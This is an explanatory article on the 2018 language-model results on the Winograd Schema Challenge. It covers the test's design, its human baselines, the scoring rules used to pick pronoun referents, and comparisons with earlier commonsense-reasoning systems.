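# The 2018 language-model results on the Winograd Schema Challenge, and whether they show commonsense understanding

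## What the Winograd Schema Challenge was built to test

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a reading test for computers. Each question gives a sentence or two with an ambiguous pronoun, and the program has to choose which of two people or things the pronoun refers to, so guessing gets 50% right on average. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) reported that language models they had trained at Google Brain correctly answered 63.7% of a standard set of 273 questions. A language model is a program that learns from ordinary text how probable each next word is, given the words before it. The best earlier system they cited had scored 52.8%, using knowledge bases (collections of facts that people write or check for machines to use) and training on questions with known answers.

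Trinh and Le's conclusion went beyond the score. In many cases, the word that most influenced the models' choice was also the word that determines the right answer, and they took this to indicate "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". Judging that claim requires knowing what the questions demand of a reader and how their writers tried to prevent programs from answering correctly without such knowledge.

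### The councilmen and the trophy

The test takes its name from Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who used this example in 1972:

- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they [feared/advocated] violence.

Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen when the verb is "feared" and the demonstrators when it is "advocated", though the grammar is the same. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, an online list that Ernest Davis of New York University maintains, gives an earlier wording from Winograd's 1970 thesis, in which a group of women want the permit. The list also notes Winograd's point that anyone translating the sentence into French has to know who "they" are, because the French pronoun has a gender.

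A pair like this is called a Winograd schema. Its two sentences are called twins, the word that differs between them is the special word, and the two noun phrases the pronoun could refer to are the candidates. Later writers most often cite this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

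People answer such questions using common sense, which in this field means everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that adults share and rarely state. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz give an example in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A customer walks into a bank and stabs a teller, and "he" is immediately taken to the emergency room. The reader knows that stabbing causes serious wounds, that such wounds need medical care and that emergency rooms provide it. Nothing in the text suggests that the customer is hurt, so the reader takes "he" to be the teller. If "he" goes to the police station instead, the reader takes "he" to be the customer, because stabbing is a crime and police take suspects in for questioning. Other schemas require knowing which of two stacked sacks has to be moved first, or how a man feels when someone whose college education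 he paid for acts as though he never did.

Such knowledge is surprisingly hard to write down. Bennett (2022), in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1*, spends a whole paper on the councilmen. He starts from a rule that Kehler and colleagues had proposed: if one party fears an outcome, a second party advocates it, and some item would enable the second party to bring it about, then the first party will plausibly refuse the second that item. Matching the councilmen, the demonstrators, the permit and violence to the parts of the rule gives the right answer for both sentences in the pair. But the sentence with "feared" never mentions that anyone advocates violence, so a program has no sure way to select this rule. The councilmen might fear pickpockets working the crowd, which the demonstrators don't advocate. Bennett also invents a long story about Dutch clog makers seeking a farming permit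 in Bolzano, in which the demonstrators fear violence. Readers ignore such possibilities because they assume, without noticing, that the permit is for the demonstration and that the demonstration is in the councilmen's city.

### Levesque's replacement for the Turing test

In 2010, Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed using sentences like Winograd's in an improved alternative to the Turing test. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that people judge machines by their behaviour instead of debating whether they can think. A machine passes his test if an interrogator cannot tell it from a person after a long typed conversation. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, described Levesque's alternative at length.

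The challenge's designers accepted Turing's emphasis on behaviour but objected to his use of conversation. A machine in Turing's test has to pretend to be a person, which means inventing personal details such as its height and parents, and free conversation gives it many ways to evade questions. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, fooled some people because a therapist can say very little. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of Turing's test, programs used jokes and canned small talk to get through each judge's five minutes. Two judges could also disagree about the same transcript.

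Levesque and colleagues wanted a test with a broad range of English sentences, questions that native speakers find easy, and grading that needs no expert. They considered an existing test, recognising textual entailment, in which a program must determine whether one sentence follows from another. They thought it came close, but its notion of "follows" was unclear, and in practice many of its questions were too easy. A Winograd question has two possible answers, one of which is obviously right to a person, and a machine can mark it.

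"The Winograd Schema Challenge" presents two claims about what passing the test would show. The stronger is that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense that people reserve for one another. The paper favors the weaker claim, that it is very probably behaving in a way that would show thinking in a person. Passing meant near-human accuracy, presumably close to 100%. Nobody proposed that a score in the sixties would establish either claim, though it might still be evidence of some knowledge.

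### Six conditions for a schema

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history of the test whose five authors include Davis and Morgenstern, set out what a proper schema has to satisfy. In substance:

1. The twins are identical except for one or two words.
2. Each contains two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Taken separately, the twins lead a reader to different candidates.
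4. Selectional restrictions (limits on which nouns a word can sensibly describe) do not give the answer away.
5. Simple counts of which words occur together do not give it away either.
6. Both twins sound natural and people understand them easily, ideally without noticing any ambiguity.

Levesque and colleagues illustrated the pitfalls with schemas they rejected. One begins "The women stopped taking the pills because they were" and ends with either "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence and check which noun goes with which adjective.

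Another rejected example says that a racecar zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going so fast or, in the other version, so slow. Both vehicles can go fast, so no selectional restriction rules either one out. But "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in English text, and that association alone points to the right answer. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck fixed the problem. Using personal names for the candidates also works, since "Joan" is no more associated with giving help than "Susan" is.

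Other draft questions failed because their answers were not obvious enough. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner," the winner is clearly Bill, but if "jealous" is changed to "pleased," either man could have won. The standard was that your Aunt Edna should be able to answer at once.

As Kocijan and colleagues concede, only the first two of these conditions are straightforward to check. The line between selectional restrictions and common sense is often unclear, and nobody had specified which body of text to use for the word counts.

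### Google-proofing and the use of twins

The challenge's founders required schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test over a large collection of text would reliably pick the right candidate. When Davis was unsure about a schema, he checked how many pages Google reported for the relevant phrases.

In one of Davis's schemas, Joe still loses to his uncle at tennis even though "he" is 30 years older (or, in the twin, younger). The word "uncle" could give away the answer if it were more strongly associated with "older" than with "younger". In January 2011, Google reported 14.5 million pages for "uncle older" and 9.6 million for "uncle younger", but "older" was also more common overall, with 357 million pages to 93 million for "younger". "Uncle" appeared on about 4% of the pages with "older" and 10% of those with "younger", so the association, if anything, ran the other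 way. Davis warned that such counts are notoriously unreliable.

The twins guard against a different kind of trick, which is to answer by a rule that ignores the special word. A program that always picks the first candidate answers "the trophy" in both versions of the trophy sentence, which is right with "big" and wrong with "small". The same happens if the rule favours the grammatical subject, the noun nearest the pronoun or the more common of the two nouns. Any such rule chooses the same candidate in both twins, and because the correct answers are opposite, it gets exactly one right. If the examiner draws one twin at random from each schema, as Levesque and colleagues intended, the expected score is 50%. If the program answers both twins of every schema, it scores exactly 50%.

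This protection matters because natural text is full of such regularities. Levesque and colleagues cite studies showing that an ambiguous pronoun refers to the subject of the preceding sentence more often than to the object. A program could use that pattern on ordinary prose without understanding the text.

The twins do not, however, protect against a preference that changes with the special word. A program that links "fast" with racecars and "slow" with school buses would answer both twins of the rejected schema correctly, without needing to know what overtaking is. A score reliably above 50% on complete pairs therefore shows that the special word affects the program's choices, but not whether it does so through something like knowledge of the situation or through an association between words. Only the ban on word counts guards against such associations, and it depends on the judgement of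 whoever wrote the schema.

Researchers call a clue of this kind an artefact, meaning a regularity in a test set that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test's designers wanted to measure. The designers caught the racecar artefact but missed others. Later reviewers found that 37 of the 273 questions can be answered by simple word association.

Language models make the problem harder because they contain far more statistical information than a page count. A model that estimates the probability of each word from all the preceding ones can multiply those probabilities to get the probability of a whole sentence. It can therefore pick up patterns across long stretches of text that a search for a two-word phrase would miss. Levesque and colleagues had expected that access to a large body of English "would likely not help much", provided that nobody had posted the answers on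 the web. But by 2020 systems built on language models were scoring around 90%, and in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues called Google-proofness the least achievable of the constraints.

The founders were ambivalent about statistical methods. They thought a system would most likely need explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else, together with procedures for reasoning about it. If statistics over large bodies of text worked better, "so be it". But they also wrote that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing that simulates reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. The rules therefore allowed the 2018 method, but whether it fit the spirit of the test depends on whether a model trained only to predict words acquires world knowledge, as Trinh and Le claimed.

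### The 273 questions and the 60

The standard test set is called WSC-273. Levesque's first paper contained eighteen of his own schemas, and Davis wrote another eighty-nine in 2010. The linguist Ray Jackendoff suggested four, and David Bender later supplied about twenty. Davis put the collection on the web. It has since grown to 285 individual sentences, but many researchers still report results on the first 273 so they can compare them with older ones. Because 273 is an odd number, the set cannot consist entirely of pairs, so a system that always chooses the same answer for both sentences in a pair may score slightly above or below 50%.

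The set is small because schemas are slow to write. Working an hour a day, Davis produced three an hour, "rarely fewer, almost never more". The founders had estimated that about a hundred examples would take one or two weeks. One difficulty is that English restricts pronouns in ways that have little to do with common sense. One can say that Ann has no children but Barbara has two sons, and that her children are in elementary school. But if the sentence mentions Barbara's sons first and then says that Ann has no children, "her children" seems to mean Ann's, which makes no sense. Many promising openings therefore have no usable twin. Other drafts fail because word association can give away the answer. In one about Tom's books, which are full of mistakes, "foolish" goes with "mistakes" much more readily than with "books". Davis keeps a page of such attempts, *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas*.

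Nobody has since found a way to produce good schemas in quantity. The largest attempt is WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 questions collected from paid online workers. In their 2022 history, Kocijan and colleagues judge that its schemas are often flawed and fall well short of Levesque's guidelines.

In 2014 the software company Nuance agreed to sponsor a competition, which the organisers expected to run repeatedly, but they could not write enough new schemas for that. For the qualifying round they used a second kind of question, the pronoun disambiguation problem, which they took from novels, biographies and news stories and often edited. In one from *Little Women*, Mrs. March brings a mother tea and gruel, and meanwhile "she" dresses the baby tenderly, "as if it had been her own". "She" must be Mrs. March, because "as if" implies that the baby belongs to someone else. The sixty problems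 from the 2016 contest, where the best entrant scored 58%, make up the set PDP-60. Trinh and Le reported 70.0% on it.

PDP-60 is weaker evidence of common sense than WSC-273. Its questions have no special word and mostly no twin, so a preference for subjects or recently mentioned nouns can raise a system's score. The chance level also differs. The organisers drew the sixty questions from a pool of 108, some of which had three, four or five candidates, and random guessing on that pool would score 44%.

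### How well people do

People usually score a little above 90% on Winograd schemas. The usual reference is an experiment that Bender ran in 2015 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. *Experience and Prediction* (2023) reports that 407 fluent English speakers took part and that the experiment covered 143 expert-written schemas, or 286 sentences; another account gives 403 participants. Each person answered 40 questions, taking about 15 seconds per question, and the average score was 92%. The schemas overlap heavily with WSC-273 but are not the same list, so the comparison with Trinh and Le's 63.7% is approximate. By that comparison, the 2018 models scored about 14 points above chance and 28 points below people.

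Human error does not explain all of the missing 8%. On some of Bender's schemas only 45% of answers agreed with the writer's, which is worse than chance and suggests that the sentence was at fault. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, found the same problem when they tested 89 new schemas before the contest, all written by experienced authors who knew all the conditions. They split each schema so that no participant saw both twins, and nine people answered each half. Average agreement with the intended answers was 92% and 93%. Yet on three of the 178 sentences fewer than half the participants chose the intended answer, and only 62 of the 89 schemas had at least eight out of nine people choose it for each sentence.

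The participants in that trial were 21 volunteers from around a university computer science department, and two-thirds of them were not native English speakers. Davis and colleagues draw no general conclusions about human ability from such a small group, but they did consider 90% a safe threshold for "near human" performance. The volunteers averaged 91% on the pool of 108 pronoun problems and 96.75% on the sixty used in the contest. The organisers had chosen those sixty partly because people agreed on them, so the higher figure overstates how well people do on such problems in general and is a poor benchmark for a machine's 70%.

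## How a language model picks the answer

A language model has no built-in way to answer a question about a pronoun. Trinh and Le therefore turned each Winograd question into two pieces of text and compared the probabilities that the model gave them. For the trophy sentence, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the position of the pronoun, and the two candidates.
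2. Replace "it" with each candidate, which gives one sentence ending "because the trophy is too big" and another ending "because the suitcase is too big".
3. Use the language model to compute a score for each sentence.
4. Answer with the candidate whose sentence has the higher score.

Trinh and Le did not train the models on questions with known answers. Both new sentences are stilted, since most writers would use "it", but they are about equally stilted, and the answer depends only on how they compare.

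The procedure relies on the test to supply the candidates, so the program only has to choose between them. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) later estimated how much this helps. They trained newer models on Winograd questions and found that letting a model compare the candidates, instead of judging each one separately, raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points.

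### Full and partial scoring

Suppose a sentence has n words, and write wₜ for the word at position t. The pronoun is at position k, and c is the candidate that replaces it. P(A | B) means the probability that the model gives to A when B comes before it. In this notation, the probability of the whole sentence is:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Trinh and Le tried two ways of scoring a candidate:

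Full score of c = P(w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c, wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ)

Partial score of c = P(wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c)

The full score is the probability of the entire sentence after the substitution. The partial score covers only the words after the candidate, and treats everything up to and including the candidate as given. The two are closely related:

Full score of c = P(w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) × P(c | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) × partial score of c

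The first factor, the probability of the words before the pronoun, is the same for both candidates, so it cannot affect the choice. The second factor is the probability of the candidate at that point in the sentence, and it causes any disagreement between the two rules.

### The trophy sentence in numbers

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a model gives these values to the last three words:

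| Next word | After "the trophy" | After "the suitcase" |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| too | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| big | 0.020 | 0.012 |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.000300 for the trophy and 0.000168 for the suitcase. Partial scoring therefore correctly picks the trophy.

Full scoring also includes the probability of the candidate noun itself. Suppose that after "because the" the model gives "trophy" a probability of 0.001 and "suitcase" 0.004, because "suitcase" is a more common word. Leaving out the shared opening, the scores are 0.300 and 0.672 in a million, so full scoring picks the suitcase. The rest of the sentence is about 1.8 times as probable after "trophy" as after "suitcase", but that isn't enough to offset "suitcase" itself being 4 times as probable as "trophy".

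Now change "big" to "small". Suppose "small" has a probability of 0.008 after "the trophy is too" and 0.015 after "the suitcase is too", with everything else as before. The scores for both twins, in chances per million, are:

| Special word and rule | Trophy | Suitcase | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| big, partial | 300 | 168 | trophy (right) |
| big, full | 0.300 | 0.672 | suitcase (wrong) |
| small, partial | 120 | 210 | suitcase (right) |
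| small, full | 0.120 | 0.840 | suitcase (right) |

With partial scoring, the model's answer changes when the special word changes. Full scoring gives the suitcase both times, so one of the two answers is right, as it would be for any method that always chose the same candidate.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why "big" is more probable after "trophy". The model may have learned that when one thing doesn't fit inside another, the first is often too big. Or its training text may have described trophies as big more often than it described suitcases that way. The formula allows for the first explanation, because every probability depends on all the preceding words, including "doesn't fit", but it doesn't rule out the second.

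In *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, Saba (2018) thought partial scoring was reasonable but doubted that the probabilities would change much with small grammatical words. He claimed that "is too big" would be about as probable after "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy" as it would be if "doesn't" were changed to "does", or "because" to "although". If so, the model would give the same answer even when the meaning of the sentence had changed completely. But Saba reported no measured probabilities, and the formula doesn't require these values to be equal.

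Later measurements count against the claim, at least for conjunctions. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues took 189 sentences from the Winograd set and paired each with a version that used the wrong conjunction, such as "before" in place of "but". OpenAI's first GPT model gave the original the higher score 83.1% of the time, and RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model from Facebook, did so 96.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The test is imperfect because scoring whole sentences favors common conjunctions, just as it favors common nouns. It also did not include Trinh and Le's models.

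Saba also objected that the method can't handle pronouns that refer to things the text never names. In one of his sentences, Dave wants to be a guitarist because he thinks "it" is a great-sounding instrument. "It" means the guitar, which the sentence doesn't mention. Saba concluded that the probabilities are undefined, but if somebody supplies "the guitar" as a candidate, a language model can score it like any other phrase. He is right, however, that the procedure cannot come up with the candidate on its own. Winograd questions always name both candidates, so they never test this.

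### Two corrections for rare words

The problem with "suitcase" in the invented example also occurred in practice. Trinh and Le examined the errors one of their models made under full scoring and found that the candidate's own probability was the main cause of a very large share of them. In one question, the drain is clogged with hair and "it" has to be cleaned. Full scoring picked the hair, and partial scoring picked the drain.

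Partial scoring corrects the problem by leaving the candidate's probability out. Trinh and Le also tried keeping it and dividing by the candidate's frequency:

Normalised full score of c = full score of c ÷ Count(c)

Count(c) is the number of times the candidate occurs in the training text. If "trophy" occurs 10,000 times and "suitcase" 40,000 times (these figures are also invented), the division cancels the 4 to 1 disadvantage, and the trophy wins by the same margin as under partial scoring. But if "trophy" occurs 20,000 times, the division removes only half of the disadvantage, and the suitcase still wins narrowly. The count measures how common a word is in the training text, but the model's probability also depends on the sentence so far, so dividing by the count can correct too little or too much.

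Partial scoring, however, needs something after the pronoun to score. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) quotes a question from the set in which everyone loved the oatmeal cookies and only a few people liked the chocolate chip ones. It ends, "Next time, we should make more of them." Only a full stop follows the pronoun, so partial scoring can compare only the probability of a full stop after each kind of cookie. It discards the useful evidence, which is how probable "the oatmeal cookies" is after "make more of".

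### The models and the ensembles

Trinh and Le used a type of neural network called a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It processes a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. After each word it updates the list, using learned gates to control how much of the old content to keep. The basic design had two LSTM layers of 8,192 units each, with the first feeding into the second.

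At every step, the network output a probability for each word in a vocabulary of 800,000. Computing all 800,000 probabilities for every word of the training text would have been very slow, so during training the network compared the right word with a sample of 8,192 others.

The models took in words in two ways. Word-level models looked each word up in a table of about 819 million numbers, 1,024 for each vocabulary entry. Character-level models built the 1,024 numbers from the word's spelling, using filters that scanned one to seven characters at a time. A character-level model can therefore use the resemblance between "clean" and "cleaned", which are unrelated entries in a word-level table. Both kinds of model predicted whole words, so Trinh and Le could combine their scores.

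They trained eight variants of this design, four of each kind. The variants differed in details such as the size of the internal lists and the speed of learning, and one had a single LSTM layer instead of two. Trinh and Le then formed ensembles, groups of models whose scores produce one joint answer:

- Five models, two word-level and three character-level, answered PDP-60.
- Ten models, those five and five more, answered WSC-273. One of the additions was a repeat of an existing model with a different random starting point.
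- Fourteen models produced the 63.7% on WSC-273. The last four had learned from documents that Trinh and Le selected for their overlap with the test questions.

Seven of the fourteen models were word-level and seven were character-level. Trinh and Le also trained six models on text with the word order reversed, for questions in which the special word comes before the pronoun. A separate ensemble of these six answered 58.2% of WSC-273 correctly.

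The paper does not explain how the ensemble combines its members' scores into one answer. The ensemble could average their probabilities or take a vote, for example, and the two methods can give different results. However, Trinh and Le released their code, and when Trichelair and colleagues ran it, they got the published figures of 61.54% for the ten models and 63.74% for the fourteen.

The transformer, another design, was already replacing LSTMs. It can directly use any earlier word in a passage instead of relying on a running summary. For comparison, Trinh and Le trained one transformer on Wikipedia. It answered 54.1% of WSC-273 correctly, about as well as their single LSTMs trained on general text. The substitution method works with either design because it requires only the model's probabilities.

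### How the scoring rules compared

Trinh and Le compared the three rules on ten of their models. They report that, on WSC-273, partial scoring gave far more correct answers than full or normalised scoring for every model. On PDP-122, which is PDP-60 plus 62 similar questions, normalised scoring did better than full scoring for nine of the ten.

The single-model results elsewhere in the paper favor partial scoring less clearly. A word-level model answered 56.4% of WSC-273 correctly with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring, a difference of seven questions. A character-level model scored 51.3% with both. Either that model wasn't among the ten, or the claim that partial scoring did better for every model is slightly too strong.

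On PDP-60, by contrast, full scoring beat partial scoring, by 60.0% to 53.3% for the word-level model and by 53.3% to 45.0% for the character-level model. These gaps are four and five questions, and Trinh and Le attribute them to the test's small size. They still used full scoring for their 70.0% result on PDP-60 and partial scoring for the ten-model ensemble on WSC-273, so the headline results for the two tests come from different scoring rules.

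Trinh and Le also counted how many errors partial scoring corrected. One model gave 102 wrong answers on WSC-273 under full scoring, and partial scoring corrected 64 of them, or 62.7%. Choosing answers by coin toss would be expected to correct half of the wrong answers, but also to make half of the right ones wrong. They did not report how many right answers partial scoring made wrong. With 64 corrections and no new errors, the model would have scored 86%, but nothing in the paper scored above 64% on WSC-273. Unless this model scored far higher than the best ensemble, partial scoring introduced about sixty new errors.

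Better evidence for partial scoring comes from models that Trinh and Le did not build. Trichelair and colleagues revised their paper to include GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, and applied both rules to two sizes of it:

| Model | Full scoring | Partial scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 55.68% | 61.54% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 64.47% | 69.23% |

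The gains are 16 questions for the smaller model and 13 for the larger. (Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns.)

Zhou and colleagues tested the smaller GPT-2 with a third rule. They scored the whole substituted sentence but averaged the logarithms of the word probabilities, so that a sentence would not lose merely for being longer. The model scored 51.2%, barely above chance. Averaging can change the answer only when one candidate is longer than the other, and differences in preparing the text may account for part of the gap. Even so, the same model's scores ranged from 51% to 62%, a difference nearly as large as that between guessing and Trinh and Le's best figure. A Winograd score obtained this way therefore depends on both the model and the scoring rule, and a low score may mean only that the rule was a poor test of what the model had learned.

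### From the first GPT to current tests

OpenAI's paper on the first GPT, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, appeared in June 2018, the same month as Trinh and Le's, and describes nearly the same substitution procedure. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each of the two possible referents and chose the one that gave the rest of the sentence the higher average log-probability. This rule always makes the same choice as partial scoring, because the same words follow both candidates, so using an average instead of a total doesn't affect which candidate scores higher.

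Despite the resemblance, the GPT paper isn't a second confirmation of the WSC-273 result, because Radford and colleagues used a different collection of Winograd-style sentences, by Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng. One sentence in it says that the lions ate the zebras because "they" are predators, and a program can work out who "they" are by associating lions with predators. The paper also gives no accuracy figure for the test, only a graph in which performance on several tasks, including this one, rises steadily during training. Radford and colleagues took the trend as a sign that learning to predict text also teaches a model skills that nobody trained it on. They added that an LSTM's results varied more than the transformer's.

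Partial scoring was still in regular use in 2025. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) credit it to Trinh and Le and note that the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing models, uses it for WinoGrande, the large crowdsourced set. The company Hugging Face based a public ranking of open models on the harness. In preliminary trials, Gevers and colleagues found that partial scoring gave better results than asking a model the question in words.

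A developer adding WinoGrande to a program for running language models had to rediscover why the candidate should be left out. The developer's notes appear on SemanticDiff, a site for viewing changes to software. The first version gave the model Mistral-7B about 60%, while the public ranking listed it at 78.4%. Successive changes raised the result to 73.56%, and the developer concluded that it was better to skip the candidate's own words when computing the score.

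Gevers and colleagues nonetheless see a weakness in partial scoring. It measures how natural the rest of the sentence is after each candidate, and a continuation can be more natural for reasons of grammar or style unrelated to the pronoun's meaning. They instead reword each sentence so that the candidate comes last, and then score the candidate's own words. This avoids judging the continuation, and it would suit the sentence about the cookies. But it again favors common nouns over rare ones, which partial scoring was designed to prevent. If a model does worse on the reworded sentences, the cause may be the new wording or the new scoring rule, and Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two.

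## Comparing the scores with those of earlier and later systems

The earlier system that Trinh and Le had to beat on both WSC-273 and PDP-60 came from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2016). Their paper, *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*, explains how it works and gives its scores on PDP-60. The system's 52.8% on WSC-273 appears in Trinh and Le's comparison. The last column of the table converts each accuracy into a number of correct answers.

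| Test | System | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC-273 | Liu and colleagues | 52.8% | about 144 |
| WSC-273 | One language model, general text | 56.4% | 154 |
| WSC-273 | Ten language models | 61.5% | 168 |
| WSC-273 | One language model, STORIES | 62.6% | 171 |
| WSC-273 | Fourteen language models | 63.7% | 174 |
| PDP-60 | Liu and colleagues, 2016 contest entry | 58.3% | 35 |
| PDP-60 | Liu and colleagues, later version | 66.7% | 40 |
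| PDP-60 | Five language models | 70.0% | 42 |

The single model trained on STORIES, a set of documents that Trinh and Le selected to match the test questions, answered only three fewer questions correctly than the ensemble of all fourteen models.

Trinh and Le say that they beat the earlier methods on both tests "by a large margin". The margin was 30 questions on WSC-273 but two on PDP-60. The PDP-60 margin is less impressive than the fact that the language models did without the three knowledge bases and large set of labelled examples that Liu and colleagues' system used.

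### The 2016 contest and its winner

The contest was held only once, at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Six systems entered, according to Kocijan and colleagues' 2022 history. Liu and colleagues list four scores, 58.3% for their own entry and 48.3%, 45.0% and 31.7% for three others. They put random guessing at 45% on these sixty questions, so the runner-up beat it by only two questions. According to the 2022 history, most of the other entrants had given their programs only the specific knowledge needed for the published practice examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

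Liu and colleagues' system represents each word as a vector of 100 numbers. It learns these vectors from Wikipedia by adjusting each word's vector to better predict the words within five places of it. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

Up to this point the method uses only text. Liu and colleagues then added knowledge by requiring some pairs of words to be more similar than others. They took these requirements from three sources:

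- ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts, links "car" with "drive". The two words should therefore be more similar than "car" and a word with no link to it.
- WordNet, a database of word meanings, lists synonyms and opposites, so "happy" should be closer to "glad" than to "sad".
- CauseCom, a list of causes and effects that a program extracted from text, includes the fact that winning makes people happy. "Win" should therefore be closer to "happy" than to a word that doesn't name an effect of winning.

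Together the three sources gave about 1.76 million requirements. Training then maximised this quantity:

Q − 0.01 × D

Q measures how well the vectors predict neighbouring words, and D adds up the violations of the requirements. Suppose the similarity of "happy" and "sad" is 0.7 and that of "happy" and "glad" is 0.6. The requirement that "happy" be more similar to "glad" than to "sad" fails by 0.1 and adds 0.1 to D. A requirement that the vectors meet adds nothing.

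To answer a question, the program combines the vectors of the words around the pronoun, and does the same for each candidate. A word's weight is multiplied by 0.7 with each step away from the pronoun or candidate. The program can then choose the candidate whose surroundings are most similar to the pronoun's. A second method feeds the same combined vectors to a neural network trained on 306,903 pairs of phrases from OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which people have marked the phrases that refer to the same thing. The final system weights the network's score at 70% and the similarity score at 30%.

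On PDP-60, the combined system scored 53.3% with vectors learned from text alone and 66.7% after adding all three knowledge bases, a gain of eight questions. Liu and colleagues obtained this result after the contest, on the same sixty questions, so the test was less strict than the one their contest entry had faced.

The system scored close to chance on WSC-273. Trinh and Le list 52.0% for the similarity method with added knowledge and 52.8% with the neural network added as well. In their 2020 review, Kocijan and colleagues suggest that this is because similarity of meaning and nearby words usually don't contain enough information to solve a Winograd schema. The trophy and the suitcase, for example, have almost the same words around them. Choosing between them depends on how size affects whether one thing fits inside another, and a general measure of similarity between words has no obvious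 way to represent that.

### Features, parsers and web searches

Other researchers had reported much higher figures than 52.8% before 2018, but mostly on other questions. Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng built the first such system in 2012. It described each candidate by features, numerical clues that the researchers define in advance. Trinh and Le put the number of features at nearly 70,000. Some came from Google searches and some from narrative chains, typical sequences of events involving the same person. Others measured whether a candidate made sense with the words around the pronoun. The system used 1,322 questions with known answers to learn how to weigh the features so that the right candidate ranked first.

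It then answered 73.05% of 564 new questions correctly. Haoruo Peng and colleagues raised this to 76.41% in 2015. Both figures are well above Trinh and Le's 63.7%, but Rahman and Ng's collection, which includes the sentence about the lions and zebras, is easier than WSC-273. Students wrote its questions under looser rules. A system that Juri Opitz and Anette Frank built in 2018 and trained on Rahman and Ng's questions scored 63% on that collection's test questions but 56% on WSC-273.

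Arpit Sharma and colleagues took a different approach in 2015, combining web searches and logical rules with a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence. *Using Answer Set Programming for Commonsense Reasoning in the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Sharma, 2019) illustrates a later version with the question of who was weak in "The man could not lift his son because he was so weak."

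1. The parser turns the sentence into a graph, with a node for each important word and labelled links showing, for instance, who does the lifting.
2. A search engine looks for sentences with similar actions and properties, and finds "She could not lift him because she is weak."
3. The program turns this sentence into a rule. If person 1 could not lift someone because person 2 is weak, then person 1 and person 2 are the same.
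4. The program matches the rule's graph to the question's graph. The man matches person 1 and "he" matches person 2, so the answer is the man.

The sentence from the web is useful because it is easier than the question. "She" and "him" have different genders, so it is clear who is weak.

Sharma and colleagues reported in 2015 that their system answered 49 of 71 questions correctly (69%), but they had chosen questions that called for the kinds of reasoning it could do. According to the 2020 review, Hongming Zhang and Yangqiu Song later found that the same approach scored 50% on a different selection of 92 questions. On WinoFlexi, a set of schemas written by online workers, it got 38% right and 36% wrong and left the rest unanswered, so it was right about half the time when it did answer.

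In 2017, Liu and some of the same colleagues also selected 70 questions from WSC-273 that depend on cause and effect, and their best model answered 70% of them correctly. The system that scored 52.8% on the full set extended that work.

### What Sharma's 240 answers mean

Sharma's 2019 paper reports that its new algorithm could handle 240 of 291 Winograd sentences, or 82.5%. The 2022 history gives 84.2% for the same result because it counts the total as 285.

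Neither percentage is an accuracy in the usual sense. Sharma first found that a single rule like the one in the example could settle 240 of the 291 sentences. He then wrote the graphs and rules for those 240 by hand, and the algorithm answered all of them correctly. But writing the right rule for a question requires already knowing the answer. The experiment shows that the matching step works and that one simple form of rule covers most of the collection.

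Of the other 51 sentences, 26 require the reader to combine several facts. If Mary tucks her daughter Anne into bed "so that she could work", the reader has to know that a child in bed may sleep and that a mother may be free to work while her child sleeps. The remaining 25 require the reader to judge which of two statements is more likely. If Sam tries to paint shepherds with sheep but "they" end up looking more like dogs, the reader has to judge that sheep look more like dogs than shepherds do.

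Sharma then automated the other steps one at a time. With hand-written rules but automatic parsing, the algorithm answered 200 of the 240, and parsing errors prevented it from answering the other 40. When the knowledge also came from a search engine, the algorithm answered 120. He attributes this drop to limited access to the search engine.

All 120 automatic answers were right. They cover only 41% of the 291 sentences, but a program that gave these answers and guessed the other 171 would be expected to score about 71% overall, more than any of the 2018 language models achieved. However, Sharma ran the search only on sentences that the parser had already handled correctly. Nobody knows how many wrong answers the full system would have given on the other 91 sentences, and the 2015 version's record suggests there could have been many.

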